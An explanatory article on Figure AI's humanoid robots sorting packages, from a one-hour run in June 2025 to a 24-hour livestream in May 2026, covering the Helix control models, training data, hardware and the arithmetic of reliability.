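# Figure AI's humanoid endurance runs: from a one-hour package-sorting test in 2025 to more than 24 hours in May 2026

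## The job, the company and the robots

On 13 May 2026 Figure AI, a Californian company that builds humanoid robots, began livestreaming its robots sorting packages. It had planned an eight-hour shift. The robots ran for more than 24 hours, as TechRepublic reported in *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*, and the company says they continued to 200. Eleven months earlier the company had shown an hour of the same work, which Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* describes as fully autonomous.

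### The sorting task

A mix of boxes, padded envelopes and plastic bags reaches the robot in a heap or on a moving belt. The robot takes one package, finds the barcode and sets the package on a conveyor with the barcode face down, so that a scanner can read it. Figure's *Scaling Helix*, a technical report from June 2025, measures success by seconds per package and by the share of packages that end up the right way round for the scanner.

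Parcel companies call this step, which comes after unloading and before automatic sorting, induction. At the US Postal Service, for example, workers load packages onto a machine called the Single Induction Package Sorter, in some plants with the help of a mechanical dumper and a feeder belt. The machine reads each address and sends the package to the right bin, and other workers take away the full bins. The recommended crew is two loaders and three people on the bins, according to *The Single Induction Package Sorter Machine Deployment and Performance* (USPS Office of Inspector General, 2023).

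Figure's robots did only the loaders' part of the job. Humanoid.guide reported in *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* that the roboticist Ayanna Howard objected to the May 2026 stream for this reason, saying that a robot in a real logistics centre must also handle a much wider range of objects, movements and exceptions.

Still, a sorting line depends on this step. On an older Postal Service machine with five hand-fed stations, workers have to place each package with the address facing up (whether it should face up or down depends on the scanner's position). At a plant in Columbus, Ohio, auditors saw employees ignore the template for aligning packages. Bad placement can cause later sorting problems or even shut down the system, according to the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Small Package Sorting System Performance* (2020).

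Robots without legs have done similar work for years. Amazon's Robin fleet uses fixed arms to pick packages from a pile on a conveyor belt and set them on small mobile robots. The fleet was already handling up to five million packages a day when *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) appeared. Figure had to show that a general-purpose body with two hands could do such a job and keep doing it.

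Soft packages cause most of the difficulty because, unlike rigid boxes, they fold and crumple when gripped, and the label can disappear into a crease. Figure says its robot learned from human examples to flick soft bags over, pinch flat envelopes, and pat wrinkled plastic smooth so that the scanner can read the code. Packages also lie on top of one another. *Vision Based Picking System for Automatic Express Package Dispatching* (2019) identifies picking one package out of an overlapping pile as the main difficulty for a robot on a parcel line, where human workers turn over any package whose label they cannot see.

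Even a mature picking system misses some packages. In *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction*, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of Amazon's picking software on test stations modelled on Robin, with a million picks for each. The older version missed 2.23 per cent of its picks and the newer one 1.80 per cent. Both picked up more than one package at a time in a little under 1 per cent of cases. The robot has to make a second attempt when a package falls back onto the belt, and a person has to step in when one falls off it.

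### How fast people do it

Brett Adcock, Figure's founder and chief executive, says that people take three seconds per package and that the robots have reached that pace, TechRadar reported. Other sources give rates for similar work, though not for exactly this task. The two Postal Service audits give packages per machine hour, which one can divide by the number of stations or loaders. Parcel Industry's *Choosing a Singulation Method* gives a rate for one person separating parcels by hand while unloading a truck. Plus One Robotics' *Pennsylvania Facility Turns its Sorter into a 24/7 Revenue Engine* gives a maximum rate for manual induction, but the company sells robots for the job, and the conversion below assumes that the maximum applies to one person.

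| Work | Packages per person per hour | Seconds per package |
|---|---|---|
| Adcock's figure for people | 1,200 | 3.0 |
| Postal Service five-station machine, goal | 900 | 4.0 |
| Same machine, national average, fiscal 2019 | 846 | 4.3 |
| Same machine, San Jose plant, fiscal 2018 and 2019 | 979 | 3.7 |
| Postal Service single-induction machine, average, January 2022 to June 2023 | 1,360 | 2.6 |
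| Separating parcels while unloading a truck | 850–900 | 4.0–4.2 |
| Robot vendor's ceiling for manual induction | 2,250 | 1.6 |

The postal rows assume a full crew, but the machines did not always have one. Columbus left one or two of its five stations empty, so the people at the others worked faster than the national average suggests. San Jose used all five, which makes the 3.7-second figure more reliable. The 2.6-second figure is less reliable because one understaffed plant at times had a single loader, and at others the dumper and belt did part of the work.

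Three seconds therefore looks like a fair figure for a quick worker, and is a little faster than most of the long-run averages. People may also struggle to hold that pace. *Navigating the Building Blocks of Automation in Parcel Sortation*, from the conveyor equipment maker Intralox, warns that fully manual sorting takes so much concentration that shifts may have to be shorter.

### Figure AI and its robots

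Adcock founded the company in Sunnyvale, California, in 2022 with $100 million of his own money (Zou, Parikh and Segal, *Figure*, 2025). He had previously co-founded an online recruitment marketplace and Archer Aviation, which builds electric aircraft. Figure's stated aim is to build a human-sized robot that can take over manual labour, first in businesses and later in homes.

Figure was valued at $2.6 billion in February 2024, according to Sacra, an investment research firm. Its valuation had reached $39 billion by September 2025, when the company announced a funding round of more than $1 billion. Parkway Venture Capital led the round, and the other investors included Nvidia, Brookfield Asset Management and Intel Capital. In October 2026, Nvidia was in talks to invest another $1 billion, according to The News International's *Nvidia eyes major investment in Figure AI robotics* (2026).

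A company valued that highly has strong reasons to make its robots look good. 周 (2026), in *390亿美元，全球具身智能顶流Figure的三重泡沫*, a Chinese article that draws on a Forbes profile of Adcock, argues that the valuation depended heavily on robot fleets that two large customers, the carmaker BMW and the parcel carrier UPS, had not yet deployed. Because UPS is one of those customers, Figure has much to gain from a convincing display of parcel sorting.

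Figure 02 (F.02), which the company unveiled in August 2024, did the one-hour run and the work at BMW in 2025. It has six cameras and hands with 16 degrees of freedom, meaning 16 independent ways to move. Figure 03 (F.03) followed in October 2025 and did the long run of May 2026. According to Sacra, it is 5 feet 8 inches (173 cm) tall, weighs 61 kilograms, can carry up to 20 kilograms and works for about five hours on one battery.

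### How the robots learn the job

The robots' control software, Helix, is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The first version, from February 2025, controlled the upper body, and Helix-02, from January 2026, controls the whole body.

The part of Helix that controls the arms and hands is a policy, a learned rule that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. Engineers don't write separate instructions for handling items such as padded envelopes. In the June 2025 version, the policy took in recent camera frames, the recent positions of the hands, torso and head, and the forces the robot was applying. It then produced a short stretch of motion, at 200 steps per second, and repeated the process with new readings, so the next stretch could adjust if a bag slipped.

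A policy of this kind learns from demonstration data, which are recordings of people steering the robot through the task. Eight hours of well-chosen recordings were enough to train a working package-sorting policy, according to Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*, published in February 2025. The team discarded recordings in which the operator was slow, missed or failed. It kept those in which the operator corrected a mishap caused by chance rather than bad steering, so that the policy had some examples of recovery to learn from. The policy trained on the selected recordings had 40 per cent higher throughput than one trained on the unselected set, with a third less data.

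The people who make these recordings use teleoperation, which means they control a robot from a distance. This is an ordinary method for training, but it would defeat the purpose of a public test of autonomy. Some viewers of the May 2026 stream suspected that the robots were being teleoperated.

Onboard inference means that the trained neural network runs on the robot's own computers rather than on a remote server. Sacra reports that Figure's robot uses two low-power graphics chips, one for higher-level planning and the other for fast control. A robot with this arrangement can keep working when its network connection drops, but the chips add heat inside the body and draw on the same battery as the motors.

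### Why the length of a run matters

A short edited clip is weak evidence that a robot is reliable. In June 2026 Figure published a video of four of its robots in a BMW factory. According to 周, BMW said only one of them had done the work, and Figure had sent five to ten employees to help the filming go smoothly. Fortune had questioned Figure's description of its BMW work more than a year earlier, in Del Rey's *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI ...* (2025).

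Clips can mislead even when nothing is staged, because a company can film until it gets a good take. If a robot completes a task in one attempt out of five, ten attempts give an 89 per cent chance of at least one success, and viewers see only the successful take.

A clip can also hide resets. Ordinary research tests use them too, but openly. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes a policy that had to move 30 bags from a bin into a package box, with one minute per bag. Testers took the bag away at the end of each attempt, whether or not the robot had succeeded. This is a sensible way to measure a success rate, but it meant the robot never had to deal with the lasting effects of its mistakes, which included grabbing several bags at once, dropping a bag outside the box, and failed recovery attempts.

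Figure had the same problem in early 2025 when it sped up its robot's movements. The robot handled packages faster with speed increases of up to 50 per cent. Beyond that, its movements became too imprecise and it needed frequent resets. Its effective throughput fell as a result, but a video cut between two resets would not have shown the drop.

Rare faults are a matter of arithmetic. If each package carries a chance *p* of a fault that stops the work, and the faults are independent, then the chance of seeing none in *n* packages is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Take a fault that strikes once in 5,000 packages, and a pace of three seconds per package:

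- a two-minute clip covers 40 packages and looks perfect 99 per cent of the time;
- an hour covers 1,200 packages and looks perfect 79 per cent of the time;
- an eight-hour shift covers 9,600, and the chance of a clean run is 15 per cent;
- a full day covers 28,800, and the chance is 0.3 per cent.

The one in 5,000 is an invented rate, but the pattern holds for any rare fault. Many such faults begin with a situation that is out of distribution, meaning unlike those the policy was trained on, where its output is unreliable. An odd package or a strange tangle of bags may turn up once in several hours. The formula is also too optimistic because it treats the last hour as no harder than the first. Motors and electronics heat up, and joints and cables wear. Figure learned some of this at BMW, where Figure 02 worked for more than 1,250 hours. Sacra reports that Figure used the experience, especially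 with the forearm and wrist electronics, to make Figure 03 sturdier and simpler to cool.

Eight hours is also the length of a Postal Service tour, or shift. There are three tours a day, so a 24-hour run covers a plant's whole daily cycle. A Figure 03 runs for about five hours on a charge, which is plenty for an hour of sorting but too short for an eight-hour shift. To keep the line moving, a second robot has to take over when the first needs to recharge.

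## The one-hour run of June 2025

A single Figure 02 did the one-hour run, so Figure did not yet need robots that could relieve one another. Most of the work went into the control policy. On the day the video came out, project lead Louis Foucard wrote that developing the policy for this job had taken the past six months. Superintelligence's newsletter issue from that week, *Figure.02's Groundbreaking Breakthrough*, reproduces his post alongside the company's announcement.

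### The first sorting system, February 2025

Figure first showed its robots sorting packages in February 2025, a week after announcing Helix. Figure's *Helix* describes a two-part model. System 2 is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Seven to nine times a second, it turns camera images and a written instruction into a list of numbers that summarizes the scene and the task. System 1, which has 80 million parameters, combines that list with fresh images and outputs target positions for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second.

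System 1 matters most in package sorting because a bag can slip in a fraction of a second and the instruction never changes. The February work concentrated on System 1.

The original System 1 used a single camera view, from which distance is hard to judge. The sorting version used two cameras and merged their images at several levels of detail before the network generated a movement, so the second camera added little computation. Figure reports that the two-camera version had 60 per cent higher throughput than versions without stereo vision and handled packages of different sizes better. It could also handle flat envelopes, although the training recordings contained none.

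Figure measures these gains in effective throughput, which compares the robot's pace with that of the human operators in the recordings and counts time spent on resets against the robot. A value of 1 means that the robot works as fast as those operators did when they taught it by steering a robot remotely, which is slower than sorting by hand.

Besides discarding poor recordings, Figure's staff worked with the operators to make them all handle packages the same way, which the company says improved results significantly. It does not explain why, but the training method may be the reason. Helix learned by regression, so training reduced the distance between the network's output and the operator's movement. If one operator flips a bag to the left and another flips it to the right, the output closest on average to both may be a movement halfway between them, which would not flip the bag.

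Figure also made it easier to use one policy on several robots. Individual robots differ slightly. A camera may sit at a different angle, or a joint may respond a little more slowly, so a policy trained on one robot can reach a centimetre to the side on another. Engineers usually correct this by calibrating each robot by hand, which takes too long for a fleet. Figure instead trained a model that uses a robot's own cameras to estimate the position and orientation of its hands while it works. With this self-calibration, a policy trained on one robot's data ran on several others with what Figure calls comparable performance. The company gave no numbers for the individual robots.

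### Faster than the teachers

The last and simplest of the February changes is Sport Mode, Figure's name for a technique that speeds up the robot's movements without new training. The policy produces short stretches of movement, which Figure calls action chunks. At 200 Hz, a chunk lasting 1,000 milliseconds holds 200 sets of targets. Figure's software interpolates between these to produce 160 evenly spaced sets along the same path. The robot still works through 200 sets per second, so the movement takes 800 milliseconds. Chunks of any length shorten by the same 20%.

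Figure describes this example as a 20 per cent speed-up, meaning that the movement takes 20 per cent less time, but the hand moves 25 per cent faster (1 / 0.8 = 1.25). The difference affects how to interpret the limit Figure found, since gains faded beyond a 50 per cent speed-up. If the 50 per cent refers to time saved, the robot was moving at double speed at that limit; if it refers to speed, the robot was moving 1.5 times as fast and each chunk took about 0.67*T*. The February post uses both "speed up" and "speed increase", so it is unclear which Figure meant.

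Some limit was to be expected on either reading. When an arm follows the same path *k* times as fast, its accelerations grow by *k*²:

- at 1.25 times the speed, they are 1.56 times as large;
- at 1.5 times, 2.25 times as large;
- at double speed, four times as large.

The motors have to supply the extra force, and an arm that can't keep up will lag behind its targets and round off the turns in its path. The packages also don't speed up with the arm, so a bag takes as long to fall or slide as it did when the operator made the recording. Either effect could explain the imprecise movements and frequent resets that Figure saw.

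With the 50 per cent speed-up, the robot's effective throughput was above 1, meaning it handled packages faster than the operators who had taught it. A robot that moved at least one and a half times as fast as the operators, but otherwise worked as they did, would have scored 1.5 or more. Figure's text does not give the exact score, so it's unclear how much of the extra speed the robot lost to pauses and second attempts.

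### Memory and touch

Figure later reported that the February robot took about 5 seconds per package and placed about 70 per cent of barcodes correctly, on a simpler set of packages than the one used in June. The June set added plastic bags and padded envelopes, which made the job harder, and Figure gave the robot three more kinds of input to help.

Figure ran an ablation study, comparing versions of the system with and without particular additions to see what each contributed. Every version learned from the same 60 hours of recordings. The most basic version, with a single camera view and no memory, misplaced its grip and often stood idle for long stretches. Adding stereo vision made the grips cleaner, but the robot still stood idle.

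The robot idled because its policy had no memory. A policy that receives only the current camera image and arm positions gets almost the same input after ten seconds of standing still as after one. If it responds to that input by staying still, it can remain still until something in the scene changes. Longer action chunks could have gotten the robot past these pauses, but they would also have slowed its reaction to a slipping package, so Figure looked for another solution.

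The first change was visual memory. The network combines information from recent video frames, so a label seen only briefly can still affect what the robot does next. This mainly helped with turning packages. A label can be on any side, and a policy without memory has no record of which sides have already faced the camera, so the robot sometimes turned a package again unnecessarily. With visual memory, it could make several small turns in a sensible order. The change cut the average time per package by another half-second.

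State history is a record of where the hands, torso and head have just been. It let the policy track how long the robot had been doing something, and the long pauses went away. It also let the policy produce new chunks more often while keeping movements continuous, so the robot could start correcting sooner if a grip failed halfway.

Force feedback adds measurements of the forces the robot exerts on packages and its surroundings. Contact is hard to judge from camera images because the hand often hides the spot where it touches the package. With force readings, the robot can stop lowering its hand when it meets the belt, and it can hold a rigid box firmly without squeezing too hard. Figure says the readings also kept the robot from pushing against its surroundings so hard that it risked losing its balance, a danger that a robot arm bolted to the floor doesn't have.

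With state history and force feedback, the robot oriented 94 per cent of barcodes correctly on the first pass. Figure describes the combined effect of the two, but elsewhere in the same report it calls visual memory the key to the improvement in barcode placement. Both statements may be true, since a robot has to find the label and then turn the package without dropping it, but the report does not show how much each part would have achieved alone.

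The June policy could also hand a package to a person. Figure's training data included a few recordings in which someone waited with an outstretched hand and the operator handed them the package. After training, the robot handed over a package whenever a hand appeared and otherwise used the conveyor, without anyone switching modes. The example shows that a few recordings can be enough to add a behaviour to such a policy. It also means that a person who reaches into the work area can change what the robot does.

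### More recordings, and a headline that mixes two models

In February Figure had argued that for a single job the quality of the recordings mattered much more than their quantity, and it had used only eight hours of them. (The general Helix model learned from about 500 hours covering many tasks.) In June the company tested the effect of quantity by training the same network on roughly 10, 20, 40 and 60 hours of sorting. Between the smallest and the largest set, the time per package fell from 6.84 to 4.31 seconds and the share of correctly placed barcodes rose from 88.2 to 94.4 per cent. Figure's announcement on social media, which Superintelligence quotes, gave the starting time as 6.3 seconds, which would make the gain in throughput about 47 per cent rather than the 58 per cent in the technical report.

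The two findings are compatible because removing bad recordings keeps the robot from learning bad habits, and adding good ones then covers more kinds of packages and mishaps. Results kept improving as the dataset grew, so Figure concluded that it still needed more data.

Figure then gave the part of the network that produces the movements 50 per cent more parameters, which cut the time to 4.05 seconds per package. The report's opening summary lists that time beside a barcode success rate of about 95 per cent, but the two figures come from different models. The body of the report gives the 4.05-second model's accuracy only as "above 92%", and attributes the 94.4 per cent rate to the slower model, which took 4.31 seconds.

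The table converts Figure's results into packages per hour.

| Version | Seconds per package | Barcodes placed correctly | Packages per hour | Placed wrongly per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025, simpler packages | about 5.0 | about 70% | 720 | 216 |
| June network, 10 hours of recordings | 6.84 | 88.2% | 526 | 62 |
| June network, 60 hours of recordings | 4.31 | 94.4% | 835 | 47 |
| Enlarged June network, 60 hours | 4.05 | above 92% | 889 | up to 71 |
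| Figure's headline pair | 4.05 | about 95% | 889 | 44 |

If the enlarged network's accuracy was just over 92 per cent, it placed about 29 more packages an hour correctly than the slower network, and about 24 more incorrectly. Speed may matter more than accuracy where a second scanner or a return belt catches misplaced packages, but the slower robot is probably better if a person has to pick them out by hand.

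Press coverage mostly repeated the two favourable figures. *Watching This Humanoid Robot Sort Packages Is Quite Something* (Tangermann, Futurism) reported just over four seconds and 95 per cent, but added that making such robots cheap and reliable enough to replace people on a large scale would probably remain a serious challenge. *After Working Alone for an Hour, the Figure 02 Robot Can Retain* (Márquez) gave the more exact 94.4 per cent and omitted the 4.05 seconds.

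All the June percentages measure how often a package lay the right way for scanning, which is not quite the same as how often a scanner read the code. The text of the report also doesn't give the number of test packages. If Figure tried each network on 500, the rise from 88.2 to 94.4 per cent would be far too large to be luck, but the gap between 94.4 and 92 per cent could easily be chance. So the evidence that more recordings helped is fairly good, but it is uncertain whether enlarging the network reduced accuracy.

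### The filmed hour

On 7 June 2025, Figure posted an uncut video of one Figure 02 robot sorting packages for 60 minutes. The robot took packages from a pile, turned them, patted down the wrinkled ones and set them on a conveyor. According to The Rundown's *Figure 02 now sorts like a pro*, it ran for the full hour without overheating. Márquez reported that the robot worked without interruption and needed no direct intervention, which matches the company's description.

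Figure could not hide a reset or a long pause in an uncut video. It could still have filmed several hours and published the best one, but a robot that broke down every few minutes would hardly ever work for a full hour without stopping.

Neither Figure's technical report nor the coverage in The Rundown, Futurism and Xataka On, where Márquez's article appeared, contains a package count or a list of the errors in the video. Based on the test results, the robot would have handled between 835 and 889 packages if it kept to its average pace, depending on which of the two 60-hour networks was running. At the corresponding error rates, between 47 and 71 packages would have ended up with the barcode facing the wrong way, or about one a minute. The hour could still accurately be called "uninterrupted", because a package error does not stop the work. In a real plant, though, a person or machine would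 have to deal with those packages.

The estimated pace, ignoring errors, is close to the national average of 846 packages per person per hour on the Postal Service's older five-station machine. It is well below the pace Adcock gives for people, which is three seconds per package, or 1,200 an hour.

The technical report describes Helix improving through retraining: operators record more examples, engineers train the network again, and the new version does better in tests. It does not describe a robot improving during a shift. The one-hour run tested a finished policy, so the robot would not have learned from its mistakes along the way. Some accounts claimed more than this evidence supports. Figure's announcement of the video said that performance "continuously improves over time", and Superintelligence told its readers that Helix learns directly in the working world and not in the lab.

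An hour was also too short to test the battery. Contrary Research gives a running time of five hours for Figure 01, the previous model. If Figure 02 lasted about as long, it finished the video with most of its charge left. The lack of overheating is mildly encouraging, because an hour of steady movement warms up the motors. But it is almost no evidence about wear, which Figure could study better at BMW. Rare faults also had little time to appear.

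The run used only one robot, so it did not test the self-calibration that Figure had described in February. In a longer shift, a second robot would have to take over at the same belt with the same policy and work as quickly and accurately as the first. It would also have to walk there, and the June 2025 version of Helix did not control the legs. Figure first combined walking and handling in a single learned system in the next version of the model, which it presented in *Introducing Helix 02*.

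## What changed before the long run: the Figure 03 robot and the Helix-02 model

The robots that sorted packages in May 2026 were Figure 03s running Helix-02 on onboard computers, according to Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026). The biggest change from the 2025 Helix model was control of the legs.

### Adding the legs

Figure added walking in two steps. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes an intermediate version of Helix in which one network produced both hand movements and walking commands. The network learned to produce the walking commands entirely from video of people. These commands were velocities, meaning how fast the robot should move forwards or sideways and how fast it should turn. They didn't specify where to put each foot, so something else still had to control the legs.

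Arms and legs are hard to control separately because each affects the other. Lifting a package shifts a robot's balance, and taking a step changes what its hands can reach. Engineers have usually written one controller for walking and another for handling, with rules for switching between them, so the robot walks, stops, steadies itself, reaches and grasps before walking again. Figure calls these switches slow and brittle, and designed Helix-02 to work without them.

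A package sorter stands in one place except when walking to and from its station, but leaning to reach the far side of a heap or pressing down on packages can upset its balance. TechRepublic also points out that the robots had to hold their position and adapt to the conveyor for the whole shift.

### Three networks at three speeds

Helix-02 has three layers, which Figure calls System 2, System 1 and System 0. The first Helix had only System 2 and System 1.

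| Layer | What goes in | What comes out | Updates per second | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Camera images and an instruction | Numbers that summarize the scene and the goal | 7–9 in the first Helix, unpublished for Helix-02 | 7 billion in the first Helix, unpublished for Helix-02 |
| System 1 | Head and palm cameras, fingertip sensors, the state of the body, System 2's output | A target for every joint | 200 | 80 million in the first Helix, unpublished for Helix-02 |
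| System 0 | The state of the joints, the motion of the body, System 1's targets | Motor commands | 1,000 | 10 million |

**System 2** interprets the scene and sets the goal. A typical instruction for the first Helix was to pick up the ketchup. Helix-02 can also take instructions that involve walking, such as carrying bowls to a counter or going back to a rack for the cups, though System 2 does not plan the footsteps.

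In the first Helix, System 2 ran in the background on one chip and kept overwriting a numerical summary in shared memory. System 1 ran on the other chip and used whatever summary was there. System 1 therefore never had to wait, but the summary it used was always slightly out of date. Figure built the same delay into the training so that the network learned to work with old summaries. In Helix-02, System 1 still depends on System 2's output, though Figure has not said whether the timing works the same way.

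**System 1** turns what the robot senses into movement. In the first Helix, it produced 35 numbers at a time. For each arm, these gave only the wrist's position and angle, so other software had to work out how to bend the elbow and shoulder. In Helix-02, it sets a target for every joint in the body, including the legs. It also takes new input from cameras in the palms and touch sensors in the fingertips.

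**System 0**, the new layer, carries out System 1's targets while keeping the robot upright. It has no camera input and works only from the body's motion and joint positions.

Balance needs a faster layer than scene understanding does because a standing robot behaves somewhat like an upside-down pendulum. Without correction, a small lean grows by a factor of e^(t/τ) after *t* seconds, where τ = √(h/g), *h* is the height of the centre of mass and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If *h* is 0.9 metres, τ is about 0.3 seconds. By this rough calculation, the lean would grow by half between updates of the first Helix's System 2, which are about an eighth of a second apart. It would grow by less than 2 per cent between updates of System 1 and by about 0.3 per cent between updates of System 0.

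By this measure, 200 updates a second would be enough to stay upright. The choice of 1,000 probably has more to do with contact, because forces can change within a few thousandths of a second when a hand hits a conveyor or a foot lands.

### How Figure trained System 0

Figure started with more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement. A person's limbs differ from the robot's in length and range of motion, so Figure first had to convert the recordings into angles for the robot's joints, a step called retargeting.

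Figure then trained the network to follow these movements in simulation using reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error in which a score measures how well the network did. The network had to learn the forces this way because a recording shows where a knee went but not how hard a motor must push to get it there without the robot falling over.

Figure used the human recordings as a common target for walking, turning, crouching and other skills, rather than writing the usual separate scoring formula for each. This also makes the robot move more like a person, but the main benefit for a package sorter is that one network controls leaning, reaching and stepping, with no switch between them.

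Figure ran more than 200,000 simulations in parallel and varied the physics across them, a technique called domain randomization. Engineers typically vary properties such as friction, weight and motor strength, though Figure does not list what it varied. A network trained in only one simulated world tends to exploit that world's quirks and fail on a real floor. Varying the physics makes the network more likely to handle the real world as another variation.

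The same training should help when several robots share a job, because no two robots are exactly alike. Figure says System 0 works across its fleet. The training might also help a single robot late in a long shift, when its motors are hot and its joints have worn a little, but Figure has reported no test of this.

System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ code, though that number doesn't measure how much better the robot balances. When hand-written code makes a robot stumble, an engineer can often trace the stumble to a particular rule and change it. A network like System 0 has no such rule, so the engineer has to retrain it and check that nothing else got worse. However, hand-written rules cover only the situations that somebody thought of, and a long shift is likely to produce others.

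Helix-02 has three layers that run at different speeds, one of which Figure trained entirely in simulation. Learned networks now handle every step from camera image to motor command, with no hand-written controller for walking or balance. Figure loosely describes this as a single neural system, and The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* refers, just as loosely, to a single neural network for the entire body.

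### One package, from camera to motor

Suppose a padded envelope lies across a box with its label hidden, and the robot takes three seconds to handle it. The package and times are invented, but the division of labour follows Figure's description of the three systems.

- **Before the robot moves**, System 2's goal is the same as for the previous package: put the next one on the conveyor with its barcode down. Its output hardly changes.
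- **From 0 to 0.8 seconds**, System 1 moves the right hand towards the near edge of the envelope and tilts the torso forward. The outstretched arm shifts the robot's weight, and System 0 adjusts the hips and ankles to keep it from tipping.
- **From 0.8 to 1.2 seconds**, the hand blocks the head cameras' view. The palm camera still shows the edge of the envelope, and the fingertip sensors register contact. The envelope starts to slip, the pressure on the fingertips changes, and System 1 tightens the grip within a few of its updates, or a few hundredths of a second.
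- **From 1.2 to 2.2 seconds**, the robot turns the envelope and the label comes into view. System 1 keeps turning it until the barcode faces down.
- **From 2.2 to 3 seconds**, the right hand presses the envelope onto the conveyor while the left hand reaches for the next package. The belt pushes back, and System 0 absorbs the push.

In those three seconds, System 0 would issue 3,000 sets of motor commands and System 1 would produce 600 sets of targets. System 2 would update 21 to 27 times if it still runs at its old speed.

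According to Particle.news' *Figure AI Says Helix-02 Humanoids Pass 24-Hour Fully Autonomous Run*, Figure says the policy finds barcodes directly in the camera images, so the robot needs no separate barcode reader. Figure also says that an automatic reset follows if the policy gets stuck.

Different mistakes in this example would come from different systems. If the envelope lands with its barcode up, the error is almost certainly in System 1, because System 0 receives no images and can't distinguish one side of a package from the other. That mistake would affect only one package. If the robot loses its footing, which could end the run, the error may be in System 0 even though System 1 chose a sensible movement.

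### A body with better eyes and hands

Figure redesigned nearly every component of the robot for Figure 03, partly to make it cheaper to mass-produce and suitable for homes. Several of the changes are also relevant to package sorting.

Each camera on Figure 03 has a 60 per cent wider field of view than those on Figure 02, twice the frame rate and a quarter of the latency, the delay between an event and its image reaching the network. The wider view should let the robot see more of the heap and the conveyor without turning its head. The shorter delay matters most when something is moving. Figure gives no absolute times, but if the old delay was 100 milliseconds, a hand moving at one metre per second would travel 10 centimetres before the image reached the network, compared with 2.5 centimetres at the new delay.

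The palm cameras let the robot see what its hand blocks from the head cameras' view. In June 2025, Figure's robot had to rely on memory and force readings instead.

Each fingertip has a sensor that detects about three grams of pressure, roughly the weight of a paperclip. This sensitivity is more useful for catching a slip than for detecting that the robot is holding a package, which weighs far more. Figure says the sensors let Helix distinguish a secure grip from one that is about to fail. The company developed them itself after finding that the ones on the market could not withstand real use. Durability matters for a robot that touches more than a thousand packages an hour.

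The fingertips are also softer than before, so more of their surface touches the object. Figure says the new hands can grip soft plastic bags more steadily. These bags caused much of the trouble in the 2025 sorting task.

Some people in robotics doubt that a factory robot needs a humanlike hand. Popular Science's *Robot hands are becoming more human* quotes a developer named Rodriguez, whose team decided against more fingers because unnecessary ones lower reliability, raise costs and slow development. The argument has some force for an endurance run, since every extra joint is another part that can fail. Figure wants the same robot to work in homes, where five fingers are more useful, so its package sorters may be more complex than their job requires.

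Figure 03's actuators, the motor units that move the joints, can run at up to twice the speed of the old ones and produce more torque for their weight, though Figure has not published how much more. The company says these changes matter most for picking up and placing objects faster. The robot can't necessarily sort twice as fast, because the limits that Sport Mode ran into still apply.

The claimed results fit this. The best 2025 policy took 4.05 seconds per package, and Adcock says the 2026 robots took three seconds, which would be a 35 per cent increase in throughput.

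Figure 03 is also 9 per cent lighter than Figure 02, charges through its feet, and can upload data wirelessly at 10 gigabits per second. At that rate a terabyte takes a little over 13 minutes to upload, so a robot could send much of a shift's recordings for use in retraining while it charges.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the robot's body and how much from the model. Figure's announcement of Helix-02 includes no ablation study of the palm cameras, touch sensors or System 0. A comparison on the old hardware is now unlikely because Figure has retired its Figure 02 fleet. It announced this on 30 September 2026 in *F.02 Decommission* (2026), saying it had done so by having robots jump into molten steel at a Finnish foundry. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that a small number remain in storage.

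### Four minutes in a kitchen

Figure introduced Helix-02 in January 2026 with a video of a Figure 03 in a full-sized kitchen. The robot walked to a dishwasher, unloaded it, carried the dishes across the room, stacked them in cabinets, then reloaded the dishwasher and started it. When its hands were full, it closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot. The sequence of 61 actions took four minutes, with no resets and, by Figure's account, no human help.

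Figure said it believed the kitchen test was the most complex and "longest horizon" task a humanoid had completed autonomously. Horizon here means the length of a chain of steps that build on one another. By that measure, the test was the longest autonomous task Figure had published before May 2026, although the hour of package sorting in June 2025 lasted 15 times as long.

The Decoder said the video was a notable improvement on earlier demonstrations if the robot really had no help, but noted that Figure gave no error rate and did not say how many attempts the footage took. It also noted that the dishes were plastic and that it was unclear how the robot would manage in a kitchen with a different layout.

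If each of the 61 actions succeeds independently with probability *q*, and one failure ruins the whole sequence, the chance of completing it is *q*⁶¹. A robot that performed each kitchen action as reliably as the 60-hour policy of June 2025 placed barcodes, at 94.4 per cent, would complete the sequence only about 3 per cent of the time. To complete it half the time, the robot would need a success rate of 98.9 per cent on each action.

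If the robot can retry each failed action once, with the same chance of success, its reliability per action rises from 94.4 to 99.7 per cent, and its chance of finishing all 61 actions rises from 3 to 83 per cent. Figure says that the kitchen sequence included error recovery, and a robot probably could not finish the sequence often without it.

Individual mistakes matter far less in package sorting than in the kitchen task, because a badly placed package has no effect on the next one. The kitchen actions took about 3.9 seconds each, close to the time the June 2025 robot needed for a package. A robot with 94.4 per cent accuracy could therefore sort all day, though it would keep making errors. The threats to a long shift are rare faults, heat, wear and a flat battery, and the four-minute kitchen task provides almost no evidence about them.

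The sorting run provides little evidence of how well a robot can carry out long chains of different actions. Even a week of sorting packages wouldn't require it to remember earlier actions, such as leaving a cupboard open.

Later results from Figure give some idea of how often its robots complete long, varied tasks. In September 2026 the company tested Helix 2.5, the successor to Helix-02, in 30 homes that the robot had never entered. According to a Korean account of the test, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박, 2026), the robot completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent. Partial success earned no credit, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety. The robot made the bed in 67 per cent of trials and folded a set of towels in 62 per cent, but put away every toy in a living room in only 40 per cent.

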